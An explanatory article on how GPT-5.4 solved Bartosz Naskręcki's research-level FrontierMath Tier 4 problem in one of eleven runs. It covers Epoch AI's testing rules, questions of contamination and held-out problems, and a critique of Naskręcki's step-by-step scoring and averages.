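# GPT-5.4's one success in eleven attempts at Naskręcki's problem, and how the solution was checked

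## The problem and the test it was written for (2024–2025)

In March 2026 GPT-5.4, a large language model from OpenAI, solved a research-level mathematics problem by Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland. No AI model had solved the problem before. GPT-5.4 succeeded in only one of eleven attempts, so the case also bears on how reliably AI models can do such mathematics. The problem belongs to FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that the nonprofit research group Epoch AI uses to measure how well AI models do advanced mathematics. Naskręcki, who had compared AI to a calculator the summer before, said he was deeply impressed, and news sites as far away as India reported the story.

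In a *run*, or attempt, the model starts a problem with no memory of earlier tries and ends by submitting an answer. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are roughly words or parts of words, and testers count tokens to measure and limit how much reasoning a model does. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it the question, lets it run programs, enforces the limits and collects its answer. The *answer key* is the problem author's stored answer, which a grading program compares with the model's answer.

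### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models already scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two older tests of school and competition mathematics. Scores that high no longer separate a good model from a better one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented hundreds of new problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Six leading models each solved no more than 2% of them, although they could write and run programs to test their ideas.

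Each problem has to be new and unpublished, because language models learn from huge amounts of text and may reproduce a solution that is already online. A computer also has to be able to check the answer, which is often a whole number and sometimes a matrix or a formula. Research mathematicians mostly want proofs, but judging a proof usually takes an expert's time, so a FrontierMath author has to turn a piece of theory into a question with one definite answer.

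One of the public sample problems, for instance, starts from Artin's conjecture on primitive roots. The number 2 is a primitive root modulo a prime p if its powers leave every nonzero remainder when divided by p. Dividing 2, 4, 8 and 16 by 5 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1, so 2 is a primitive root modulo 5. It is not a primitive root modulo 7, because the remainders only repeat 2, 4 and 1. The conjecture concerns how often 2 and other numbers are primitive roots. For 2, the share is roughly 37% of primes, as Epoch AI notes in *FrontierMath problems*. An author can build on a theory like this and ask for a particular number that follows from it.

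Grading by final answer is easy and objective, but the grading program ignores the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right number by unsound reasoning gets the same point as one with a complete argument. Epoch AI therefore tries to make the problems "guessproof". The answers are large numbers or complicated objects, and reviewers look for shortcuts, aiming to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%. That ceiling alone is weak protection against repeated attempts, since eleven independent guesses at 1% each would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. Most of the protection comes from the size of the particular answer. One public sample problem had the twelve-digit answer 281718171540, in a version that Epoch AI later corrected in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Nobody would guess a number like that by luck, though a model might conceivably find it by spotting a pattern in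 small cases and extending it without justification.

The answer keys can be wrong too. In 2024, Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time, and about one problem in 20 needed correction. That estimate was far too low. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems after an audit in 2026.

FrontierMath had 350 problems when GPT-5.4 took the test. The 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate questions to ones that Epoch AI describes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI published two of these as samples and bases its Tier 4 scores on the 48 it kept private, so each problem is worth about two percentage points.

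### Who paid, and what "held-out" means

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. It commissioned the 300 problems of Tiers 1–3 and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the agreement let Epoch AI publish test results freely but required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI got that permission only after the November 2024 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know the details. Epoch AI conceded that it should have told them more, and more systematically. OpenAI then commissioned the harder problems too, and this time its sponsorship was public.

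A company with access to the problems and solutions could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then partly measure memory. Epoch AI therefore withholds some of the material. In Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the text and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems. The other 20 are *held-out*, meaning Epoch AI has given OpenAI neither the questions nor the solutions. Tiers 1–3 are less protected, because OpenAI has all 290 private questions and lacks only the solutions to 53.

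It is not certain that Naskręcki's problem is one of the 20 held-out problems. *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, a piece on the commentary site Garry's List, puts it among them but gives no source. Epoch AI's announcement lists the problem as newly solved without placing it in either group. The model failed in ten of eleven attempts, so it seems unlikely to have memorised the answer, whichever group the problem is in. It is harder to rule out that the model had seen parts of the method.

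### How Naskręcki's problem came about

Naskręcki works in number theory and algebraic geometry. He received his doctorate in 2014, held research posts in places including Bayreuth and Bristol, and by 2025 was vice-dean of his faculty in Poznań. Epoch AI invited him to write a problem for Tier 4.

Work on the tier ended with a meeting in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a problem built around a technique from their own research, then make it harder with colleagues from neighbouring fields until current AI models could not solve it. The judges listed on Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* page include Ken Ono for number theory and Ravi Vakil for algebraic geometry.

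Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes thirty mathematicians working in groups of six and testing their draft problems on o4-mini, then a new OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. An author earned $7,500 for each problem the model could not solve. Contributors to Tier 4 signed a non-disclosure agreement and discussed the problems only over the messaging app Signal, for fear that e-mail might end up in a model's training data. Finding problems that o4-mini could not solve was harder than the organisers had expected. Ono gave it what he considered a good PhD-level question, and it produced a correct solution in about ten minutes. Over the weekend, the group found ten questions it could not solve.

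Choosing problems this way almost guarantees that o4-mini will do badly on the finished test, because authors discard the drafts it solves and keep those it fails. Its low score in 2025 was therefore a poor measure of how much research mathematics it could do. The effect is weaker for later models, since nobody chose the problems based on those models' failures.

Naskręcki told the Polish press agency PAP that he was instructed to design a completely new problem with no solution online (*Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass*, Science in Poland). The answer had to be a very large number so that a model could not hit on it by accident. His written solution fills 13 dense pages. He called the problem "essentially my buried scientific work" and thought that even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach to a problem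 of this kind. According to Garry's List, he had proved the underlying result about eight years earlier in a paper he never published. For FrontierMath he made it harder and tried it on o4-mini-high, which is o4-mini on a setting that allows more reasoning.

The problem is secret because Epoch AI still uses it to test models. Public information about it comes mainly from Naskręcki's short report, *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, which he released with Epoch AI's approval and with the mathematical details removed. The field is arithmetic geometry, which studies whole-number and fractional solutions of equations through the shapes the equations define. A simple example is x² + y² = 1. Its solutions form a circle, and the points with fractional coordinates, such as (3/5, 4/5), correspond to right-angled triangles with whole-number sides,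 such as 3, 4 and 5. Given one of these points, we can find all the others geometrically by drawing lines through it.

Naskręcki's problem asks for the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects, and the answer is a large integer. His official solution takes seven steps. The first identifies a simpler, lower-dimensional structure in the problem, and the last uses a symmetry to simplify the final calculation. Nobody outside the small group with access can judge how hard or original these steps are, so any estimate of the problem's difficulty relies on its author, Epoch AI and the record of models that failed.

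### The "20-year problem"

Naskręcki's problem drew on roughly two decades of expertise, but he submitted it in May 2025, less than a year before GPT-5.4 solved it. The "20-year" label in news coverage was therefore misleading. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the problem had taken nearly 20 years to design, and Garry's List put a "20-Year Math Problem" in its headline. The number comes from Naskręcki himself, who wrote on X on 5 March 2026 of a task he had "curated for about 20 years". His earlier accounts make the meaning clearer. He told PAP that he had put the expert knowledge of all his years of study and work into the problem, and Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI's limits* (2025) put the research behind it at 15 years.

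Naskręcki knew the answer to his problem when he submitted it, so the problem had not been open for 20 years. Epoch AI needed that answer to grade the attempts. GPT-5.4 still had to find the number itself, which is a considerable feat in research-level mathematics, but it did not settle an open question. This matters because ten of the eleven attempts failed. With the answer key, Epoch AI could pick out the correct one immediately, whereas a mathematician with eleven conflicting answers to an open question would have no key to check them against.

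### What Naskręcki said about AI in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Naskręcki's university, Adam Mickiewicz University, presented FrontierMath as a victory for human mathematicians. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence loses to mathematicians!*, gave o4-mini's score on the hardest problems as 6.3%, which corresponds to three of the 48 private problems. It quoted Naskręcki as saying that AI was "still like a very advanced calculator", able to carry out complex calculations without understanding deep mathematics. He added that AI could no more replace mathematics than a hammer could replace an architect. Research in Poland (2025) published the calculator remark on 29 July, and reporters quoted it the following March to show how completely he had changed his mind.

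But within weeks of the calculator remark, he predicted in the PAP interview, which Polskie Radio summarised on 21 August, that AI would correctly answer most of the benchmark's problems within two to three years. It was the hardest test that he and his colleagues could write, and models had solved only four of the 50 problems at the time. He said a model that could do this would be "a truly good mathematician". He thought AI was brilliant at combining existing knowledge but could not create new concepts, and that no current model would work out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified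 the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Tier 4 scores began to climb well before that. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had set a new record by solving six of 48 problems. Epoch AI had run the test twice, once by hand in the web application and once on its usual scaffold, and the model solved six problems each time. It solved four problems in both runs and another four in only one, for a total of eight. The conditions differed somewhat, so chance may not account for all of the variation. Counting every model, nine Tier 4 problems had now been solved at least once, and Naskręcki's was not among them.

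## How the eleven attempts were run (March 2026)

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Epoch AI had access to the model before then and ran it repeatedly on the 48 private Tier 4 problems, using its highest reasoning setting, *xhigh*. Naskręcki announced the success on X on the day of the release, so the run that solved his problem took place no later than that day.

### One run, step by step

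A run begins with a prompt containing the problem, the type of answer required and the rules, which Epoch AI has published. The model may reason in text, run Python programs, and submit an answer when it is confident. Epoch AI advises it to start with a high-level plan and summarise its findings from time to time, and asks it to check its answer and explain its reasoning before submitting. The explanation earns no points, but the problem's author can read it afterwards.

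Each Python program can run for up to 30 seconds, and the Python tool keeps nothing from one program to the next. To reuse a table, the model has to recompute it or copy the printed values into new code. Epoch AI provides eight add-on libraries for tasks such as symbolic algebra and arithmetic with very large integers. They do not include PARI/GP or Magma, two systems that number theorists often use, so the model may have to program some standard methods itself.

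Thirty seconds is plenty for experiments on small cases, but usually far too little to find a Tier 4 answer by brute force. Suppose a problem asks how many pairs (x, y) satisfy y² = x³ + 1 modulo a prime p. For p = 101, a program can test all 10,201 pairs. For a prime near ten billion, there are about 10²⁰ pairs, which would take an ordinary computer centuries to test, so the model needs a theorem or at least a much faster method.

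The model also has a token limit, which counts everything it writes and everything it reads, including the problem and the output of its programs. Once it reaches 660,000 tokens, it can no longer run programs and has to submit an answer in its next message. The run stops at 1,000,000 tokens, which leaves room for a long final message, but a model that has not submitted an answer by then scores zero.

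The model submits a short Python function named answer(), which the grading program runs for at most 30 seconds. The function can contain the answer or compute it. If the answer were 5050, for example, the model could submit a function that returns 5050 or one that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A model can therefore submit a method without first computing the result. A correct result earns one point, and anything else earns none.

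A model can normally test its function in the Python tool before submitting it, since the time limit is the same. But Naskręcki reports that GPT-5.4 was unable to run its code for the full-sized problem within the session. Yet the grading program must have finished running the correct submission within 30 seconds. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 completed its code only after passing 660,000 tokens, when it could no longer test it.

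### Did these rules apply to GPT-5.4?

The eleven attempts almost certainly used Epoch AI's usual prompt and token limits, although Epoch AI does not list the settings for these particular runs. It last changed the token limits in November 2025, and its page for the revised benchmark of June 2026 has the same prompt and limits. Epoch AI also lists models it tested under special conditions, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.4 is not among them.

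However, the list of exceptions omits Epoch AI's January 2026 test of GPT-5.2 Pro, which *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes. Epoch AI ran that test by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual connection to the model kept timing out. Better evidence comes from Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's published results. By 7 March those results included GPT-5.4 at xhigh for Tiers 1–3, alongside the models that Epoch AI had tested in the usual way. Testing by hand would also have been laborious, since ten runs on 48 problems make 480 separate conversations. Several of the eleven submissions were also programs, as one would expect with the answer() format.

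The statement that no model had solved the problem before covers some models that had a much smaller token budget than GPT-5.4. Until 13 November 2025, Epoch AI's standard scaffold stopped a run at 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the present limit. Epoch AI raised the limit because models were increasingly running out of tokens, but it then retested only a selection of recent, strong models. Naskręcki roughly estimates that each of the eleven runs used at least 100,000 tokens on reasoning alone, which would have exhausted the old budget.

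### Where the number eleven comes from

Naskręcki counts eleven independent runs under identical conditions. Epoch AI says it ran GPT-5.4 (xhigh) "an additional ten times" on Tier 4, and that one of those ten runs solved the problem. "Additional" implies an earlier run, which would make eleven, but neither Naskręcki nor Epoch AI says this explicitly.

OpenAI's figures support the view that the eleven attempts were a first run followed by ten more. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a Tier 4 score of 27.1%, or 13 of the 48 problems. OpenAI has only 28 of those problems, so it could not have tested the model on the full set by itself. The score very probably comes from a first run by Epoch AI, before the ten additional runs. This would also explain why Epoch AI reports a result for ten runs while Naskręcki writes about eleven.

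If this is right, GPT-5.4 failed on Naskręcki's problem in its first run. Most models get only one run, and with only one, GPT-5.4 would have left the problem on the unsolved list. It was the first model to solve the problem partly because Epoch AI ran it more times than most models.

GPT-5.4 solved the problem in one of eleven runs, each of which started from scratch. Epoch AI has not published the order of the runs and may have carried out several at the same time. Naskręcki's report labels the wrong runs Iter 1 to Iter 10 and the correct one Final, and he called the correct one "run 11" on X, but these labels don't establish the order. Garry's List describes ten failures followed by a breakthrough. Saying that GPT-5.4 succeeded "on the eleventh attempt" is misleading whatever the order, because it suggests that the model learned from earlier attempts, which it had no access to.

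Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on the whole tier, not just on Naskręcki's problem. The tier included 29 problems that no other run by any model had solved. GPT-5.4 solved one of the 29, Naskręcki's, which made the news. It failed all ten times on each of the other 28.

### GPT-5.4's scores on Tier 4

Repeated runs raised GPT-5.4's score. It solved 13 problems in the single run that OpenAI reports. Epoch AI gives its *pass@10* score, the share of problems it solved in at least one of ten runs, as 38%, or 18 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro, a separate and more expensive version, also scored 38%.

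| Model | Problems solved (of 48) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh), single run | 13 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh), best of ten runs | 18 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 38% |
| All models, all runs up to March 2026 | 20 | 42% |

"Best of ten" here means that a problem counts if any of the ten runs solved it. No single run necessarily solved 18.

GPT-5.4 Pro reached the same score in a single run, but OpenAI charges $180 per million output tokens for it, twelve times the $15 it charges for GPT-5.4. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 would therefore cost slightly less than one run of Pro if every run used the same number of tokens. Epoch AI does not report how many tokens the two models used.

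The two models each solved 18 of the 20 problems that any model had ever solved, so they solved at least 16 of the same problems. Of the two, only GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem, although GPT-5.4 Pro scored much higher in a single run.

The total of 20 includes every problem that any model has solved in any run. Epoch AI calls this measure "pass@the-kitchen-sink" in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. One success is enough, so Naskręcki's problem counts as much as one that GPT-5.4 solves every time. In January 2026, Epoch AI had put the total at 17. GPT-5.4 added Naskręcki's problem and GPT-5.4 Pro added another. The third addition must have come from a different model or from a correction to the benchmark.

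### Did the model have internet access?

In a post on X, reproduced by Garry's List, Naskręcki wrote that the model "has access to the internet" and that it usually has no direct access to the literature. These two remarks are hard to reconcile. In his report, he mentions only that the model could run code. The published prompt offers no search tool, although Epoch AI does not specify whether a Python program could fetch a web page.

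When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro and two other models by hand in October 2025, the models could search the web. Epoch AI considered this valid because the problems are not public and its rules allow models to look up mathematics papers. In March 2026, on the other newly solved problem, GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. Epoch AI calls this analysis preliminary and does not say whether the model found the preprint online or remembered it from training.

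The documented setup makes it more likely that GPT-5.4 worked on Naskręcki's problem without a search tool. Naskręcki did not carry out the runs himself, and his remark may have been about current models in general. With a search tool, the model could have looked up known theorems, though not Naskręcki's solution, which he had never published. If it did look up theorems, its success would be weaker evidence of how much mathematics it knew unaided.

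### How many tokens did the runs use?

According to Garry's List, Naskręcki estimated that the eleven runs used between 5 and 15 million tokens in total. The upper end does not fit Epoch AI's rules, which allowed at most 1,000,000 tokens per run, or 11 million in total. If every run had submitted its answer on reaching 660,000 tokens, the total would have been about 7.3 million. The lower end, roughly 450,000 tokens per run, is possible.

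Naskręcki's report gives a much lower figure of about 100,000 reasoning tokens per run, which would total 1.1 million, though he adds a plus sign and so presumably means a minimum. The two figures may also measure different things, since Epoch AI's limit includes the text that the model reads. Naskręcki produced the report with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and described it on X as a semi-automatic summary, so its round numbers may be imprecise. Even 11 million tokens would cost only about $165 at OpenAI's list price for output.

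### Was the problem held out from OpenAI?

Garry's List says, without citing a source, that Epoch AI withheld Naskręcki's problem from OpenAI. Naskręcki's report does not confirm this, and the published scores do not show whether it is true. Epoch AI divides GPT-5.4 Pro's score between held-out problems and problems that OpenAI has, but Pro did not solve this one. Epoch AI gives no such breakdown for the ten runs of GPT-5.4.

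The breakdowns give some idea of how much OpenAI's access matters. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems in January and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI has. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 and 7 of the 28, a difference that Epoch AI notes is not statistically significant. We would expect the opposite pattern if OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it has, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage from access. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others, but that difference is not significant either.

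Even when a problem is held out, Epoch AI has to send OpenAI the question, though not the solution, each time it tests GPT-5.4, because the model is available only as a service under OpenAI's control. Other companies can host DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, so for data security Epoch AI ran it through one of them, Fireworks, instead of sending the problems to the model's developer.

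## What the ten wrong runs and the correct one did

Epoch AI gave Naskręcki reports on all eleven runs, and he used Claude Code to turn them into a seven-page analysis that compares each run with his own solution. The transcripts of the ten wrong runs fill 26,128 lines, and the shortest has 1,909. He called the analysis "a very basic overview of the actual run data" in a post on X, which Garry's List reproduces. The analysis includes a mark for every run on every step of the solution, so readers can recompute most of its averages. Several of those averages are wrong, and some of the conclusions do not follow from the marks.

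### The seven steps

Naskręcki describes each of the seven steps only by its role. The table shows how many of the eleven runs found each step in full, in part or not at all.

| Step | Role in the solution | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Find a simpler, lower-dimensional structure | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| S2 | Compute a key invariant of the objects | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| S3 | Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
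| S4 | Derive explicit auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| S5 | Express the count through the auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| S6 | Determine which subsets meet the problem's conditions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| S7 | Use a symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

An invariant is a number that stays the same however we write an object down, such as the dimension of a shape. Steps S3 to S5 appear to replace a hard count with an easier one. The solver identifies the kind of objects the problem involves, derives other objects from them, and uses those to count. S6 determines which cases the problem allows, and S7 makes the final sum manageable.

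Naskręcki calls S7 a "global cancellation". He has not revealed the symmetry behind it, but a standard example from number theory shows how much work such a step can save. Take the equation y² = x³ + 1 modulo 7 and pair it with 3y² = x³ + 1 modulo 7. When x³ + 1 is zero, each equation has one solution y. For every other x, one equation has two solutions and the other has none, because 3 is not a square modulo 7. Each of the seven values of x therefore contributes two solutions, for a total of 14. Counted separately, the equations have 11 and 3 solutions, but we can find the total without knowing either number. The same argument works for a prime near ten billion, where counting solutions one by one would be impractical.

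### A common opening and five strategies

All eleven runs began in much the same way. In the first 20–30% of each run's tokens, GPT-5.4 recognised an algebraic structure, computed a key quantity, tested small cases by brute force, and worked out how two natural ways of counting the solutions are related. Naskręcki concludes that these steps are well within what the model can do reliably, and the evidence supports him for this problem, since every run completed them.

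The runs then diverged. Naskręcki identifies five strategies, and most runs combined two or three of them:

- Seven runs tried to split the object into a product of simpler components.
- Five used tools from analytic number theory to express the count.
- Five reasoned about the dimension of the space of parameters.
- Five classified the auxiliary objects to find out which cases qualify.
- Three extrapolated from small cases to guess the answer.

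Naskręcki also estimates how each run divided its tokens among five kinds of work, such as algebra, experiments on small cases and writing algorithms. In the six runs that ended with a program, 30–40% of the tokens went to developing it. In the others, 25–30% went to weighing strategies and expressing uncertainty. He describes the shares as approximate and does not explain how he or Claude Code classified the text.

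### Six programs, three guesses and two zeros

Naskręcki sorts the submitted answer() functions into three types. Six contained an algorithm for computing the answer, three returned an estimate based on small cases, and two returned zero.

| Run | Submission | Result | Naskręcki's score (of 7) | Score by his stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iter 1 | guess | 6.8% too high | 1 | 1.5 |
| Iter 2 | zero | wrong | 0.5 | 1 |
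| Iter 3 | zero | wrong | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Iter 4 | program | wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Iter 5 | program | wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Iter 6 | program | wrong | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Iter 7 | program | wrong | 4 | 4.5 |
| Iter 8 | guess | 6.5% too high | 0.5 | 1 |
| Iter 9 | program | wrong | 4.5 | 5 |
| Iter 10 | guess | 6.4% too high | 0.5 | 1 |
| Final | program | correct | 7 | 7 |

The rule gives one point for each step found in full and half a point for each step found in part.

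The three guesses are close to one another even though the runs had no contact. Naskręcki suspects that all three overestimated how many cases satisfy the problem's conditions. Averaging them would not have helped, because all three are too high, and their average is about 6.6% above the correct answer. Iter 10's guess was 6.4% too high, which would be an error of 64 billion if the correct answer were one trillion.

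Iter 10's guess was the closest of the three, but the run had found only parts of S1 and S2, so it shares the lowest score. Iter 9 got much further into the mathematics but, like Iter 10, got no credit from the grading program. A guess's distance from the correct number is therefore a poor measure of how much of the solution the run had found.

In the two runs that answered 0, GPT-5.4 noticed that one component of the answer vanishes and wrongly took this to mean that no cases satisfied the conditions. As a simpler example, suppose we add up x + 1 for the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3. The x terms cancel, but the seven ones remain, so the total is 7. Someone who took the cancellation to mean there was nothing to add up would answer 0.

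Iter 3 is the only wrong run that found part of S7, and it answered zero. It may have found a real cancellation and inferred too much from it, though Naskręcki doesn't make this connection. Iter 2 also answered zero, but it found no part of S3 to S7, so a run can make this error without getting as far as S7.

Much less is known about the five wrong programs. Naskręcki does not say whether they returned wrong numbers, crashed or ran past Epoch AI's 30-second limit. The difference matters because a program that ran out of time may still have used a sound method, and without a simplification like S7, a program could well be too slow. He gives individual errors only for the three guesses, but he lists Iter 10's 6.4% as the smallest error of any wrong answer. If that comparison includes the programs, any numbers they returned were further off.

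### Where the wrong runs stopped

Every run found at least part of S1 and S2. Seven runs found S2 in full, but only one found S3 in full. Naskręcki calls this a "phase transition" between surface-level analysis and deep structural insight. That is somewhat too strong, because the wrong runs typically had some idea of the later steps but did not complete them. Seven more runs found part of S3, and most runs found at least part of S4, S5 and S6.

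S7 is different because nine runs contain no trace of it. Naskręcki calls it the bottleneck, and his other remarks are consistent with that. He wrote on X that only one run reached "a critical conclusion that enabled the entire solution". He did not name the conclusion, but Garry's List also quotes him on the model's "one very nice summation trick", which sounds like S7.

The wrong runs may have lacked more than S7. The Final run was also the only one to find S3 and S5 in full. Iter 9, the best of the wrong runs, had completed S1, S2, S4 and S6. Even with S7, it would still have had gaps in S3 and S5, and an error in either could have made its answer wrong. S7 was the rarest step, but we can't tell from the marks which of the three steps made the difference, because only the Final run completed all three.

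GPT-5.4 found S7 in full once in eleven attempts, in the Final run, which started from scratch like the others. Naskręcki also writes that the model "fails to discover" S7 independently, which is not quite accurate given that run.

He calls the overall pattern the "last-mile problem" because each run finds substantial parts of the solution but cannot assemble them. This describes Iters 7 and 9 fairly well, but not Iters 2, 8 and 10, which found only parts of the first two of the seven steps. Even combined, the ten wrong runs did not contain a complete solution. Taking the best mark that any of them earned on each step gives four complete steps and three partial ones, for a total of 5.5 out of 7.

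A preliminary study by a team at ETH Zurich, described in Nature, found both kinds of failure on three problems that none of the four competing systems had solved. The problems came from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics. Sometimes the systems lacked one critical and unexpected idea, and sometimes they had the right overall approach but did not get through all the details. On Naskręcki's problem, the better wrong runs seem to have had both difficulties, with S7 missing and S3 and S5 unfinished.

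### How reliable are the step marks?

All of this depends on the marks, and Naskręcki does not say whether he assigned them himself or had Claude Code do a first pass. He wrote the problem, so he is unusually well placed to correct the marks. But he called the document a semi-automatic summary, and AI graders have known weaknesses that matter here.

*BiasScope* (2026) lists, among other biases in AI judges, a tendency to let the final answer influence how they score the reasoning. They may give high scores to flawed reasoning with a correct conclusion and undervalue sound reasoning with a wrong one. The Final run's perfect score is the most vulnerable to this bias, which could also have lowered the scores for the later steps of the wrong runs.

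AI graders also seem to have more trouble with later steps that build on earlier ones. *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared an AI model's grades with those of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. On one late part of a problem, the two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of 93% of solutions, while the model agreed with either group on only 33%. The model often spotted real mistakes but judged them more harshly than the assistants did. It sometimes marked students down for using a different approach from the instructor's.

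Even a careful human grader would face a version of this last problem, because the seven steps describe Naskręcki's own route and a run that pursued a promising alternative would score badly. A low-scoring run was far from his solution but could conceivably have been closer to another one. This is possible for the five wrong programs but unlikely for the runs that ended in a guess or a zero, since those had no working method at the end.

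### The averages

Naskręcki gives the mean score of the ten wrong runs as 2.2 out of 7. That is the correct average of the scores he lists, but the scores do not follow his own rule. Iter 8, for example, partly found two steps, which should earn it one point, but he gives it half a point. All ten scores are half a point or a full point lower than the rule gives, and under the rule their mean is 2.9. The document does not show whether the scores are too low or the step marks are too generous. The runs rank in the same order either way.

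Other averages do not match even the scores he lists:

| Quantity | Naskręcki's figure | From his listed scores | From his step marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all eleven runs | 2.68 | 2.64 | 3.27 |
| Mean, six runs that submitted programs | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.67 |
| Mean, five other runs | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Ratio of program runs to the others | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Mean, two runs that answered zero | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

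The averages 3.4 and 0.6 are calculated correctly, but each omits a run from the group it is used to describe. The 3.4 is the average for the program runs without the Final run, which Naskręcki lists as a member of that group. The 0.6 is the average for the four runs that used no tokens on developing an algorithm. He first uses it for those four, but later applies it to all the runs that did not submit a program. That larger group includes Iter 3, which has by far its highest score. Omitting Iter 3 raises the ratio between the two groups by more than omitting the Final run lowers it.

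Similar errors are common in papers written by AI agents. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from 18 such papers against the agents' own files. They found 53 claims without proper support. In 47 of these, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, quantity or run. One recurring error was reporting a single run's result as an average over several. Naskręcki's 0.5 for the two zero answers looks much like this error, since it is the score of Iter 2 alone. Outsiders can't tell whether he or Claude Code made the mistake.

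The faulty averages don't affect the basic counts. One run in eleven was correct, six submitted programs, three guessed and two answered zero. The counts for each step also agree with the individual marks, including the one complete and one partial discovery of S7. Naskręcki's conclusions about what makes a run successful are less well supported.

### Depth and breadth

One of those conclusions is that "depth beats breadth". Naskręcki says that Iters 2, 8 and 10 explored many strategies superficially, while Iters 4, 5, 7 and 9 pursued two or three in depth. The first group had a mean score of 0.5 and the second 3.6.

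If anything, his own strategy counts suggest the opposite, that breadth helped. The runs he calls broad used an average of 1.7 strategies (he gives 1.3), while those he calls deep used 2.8. Iter 2, which he places among the broad runs, used only one. Across all eleven runs, the four that used three strategies had a mean score of 4.4, and the six that used two had a mean of 1.8.

The number of strategies is also weak evidence that the better runs went deeper, because some of the strategies overlap with the steps that earn points. For example, classifying the auxiliary objects is close to S6, so a run that adopted this strategy was likely to score higher for that reason alone. Naskręcki may still be right, since he had access to far more detail than he could publish, but he has no separate measure of depth.

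### Does writing code improve the reasoning?

Naskręcki also concludes that writing code, even incorrect code, seems to make the model reason more rigorously. The runs that submitted programs did score higher, roughly three to four times as high as the others even with the corrected averages. The chance that five runs picked at random from the eleven would score as low as the five without a program is 2 in 462.

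But the cause may run in the opposite direction. A model needs a method before it can write a program to carry it out, and a run without a method can only guess. The step marks fit this explanation: all six runs that submitted programs had found at least part of S5, the counting formula, and none of the other five had found any of it. However, work on the program may have led to the formula, and the marks don't show which came first. S5 also earns points, so part of the difference in scores comes directly from finding the formula.

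The eleven runs also do not show that submitting a program makes a correct answer more likely. Six runs submitted programs and only one run was correct, so if success were random, there would be a 55% chance that the correct run was one of those six.

Testing the claim requires a controlled comparison. Researchers have run similar ones, giving models the same problems with and without a Python tool. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) found that a model with the tool solved more competition problems over repeated attempts, including problems that depend more on abstract insight than on computation. They also proved that the tool extends what a model can do, using a function whose outputs look random. A model with the tool can run the function, but a model that only writes text has to guess the output. If the output has 40 binary digits, the chance of guessing it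 correctly is about one in a trillion.

Models can get more answers right without reasoning more rigorously. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems. With the tool, the models' average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but their solutions left out slightly more of the reasoning steps in the reference solutions (48.8%, compared with 46.2%). In what Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call *tool-induced myopia*, a model checks many examples by computer and skips the argument that would justify the general result. Most of the models reasoned worse as they used the tool more often.

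These differences are small, and an AI model judged the reasoning. When that judge compared solutions directly, it preferred those written with the tool for two of the seven models. The problems were also much easier than those in Tier 4. Still, the results don't support the idea that code makes a model reason more carefully.

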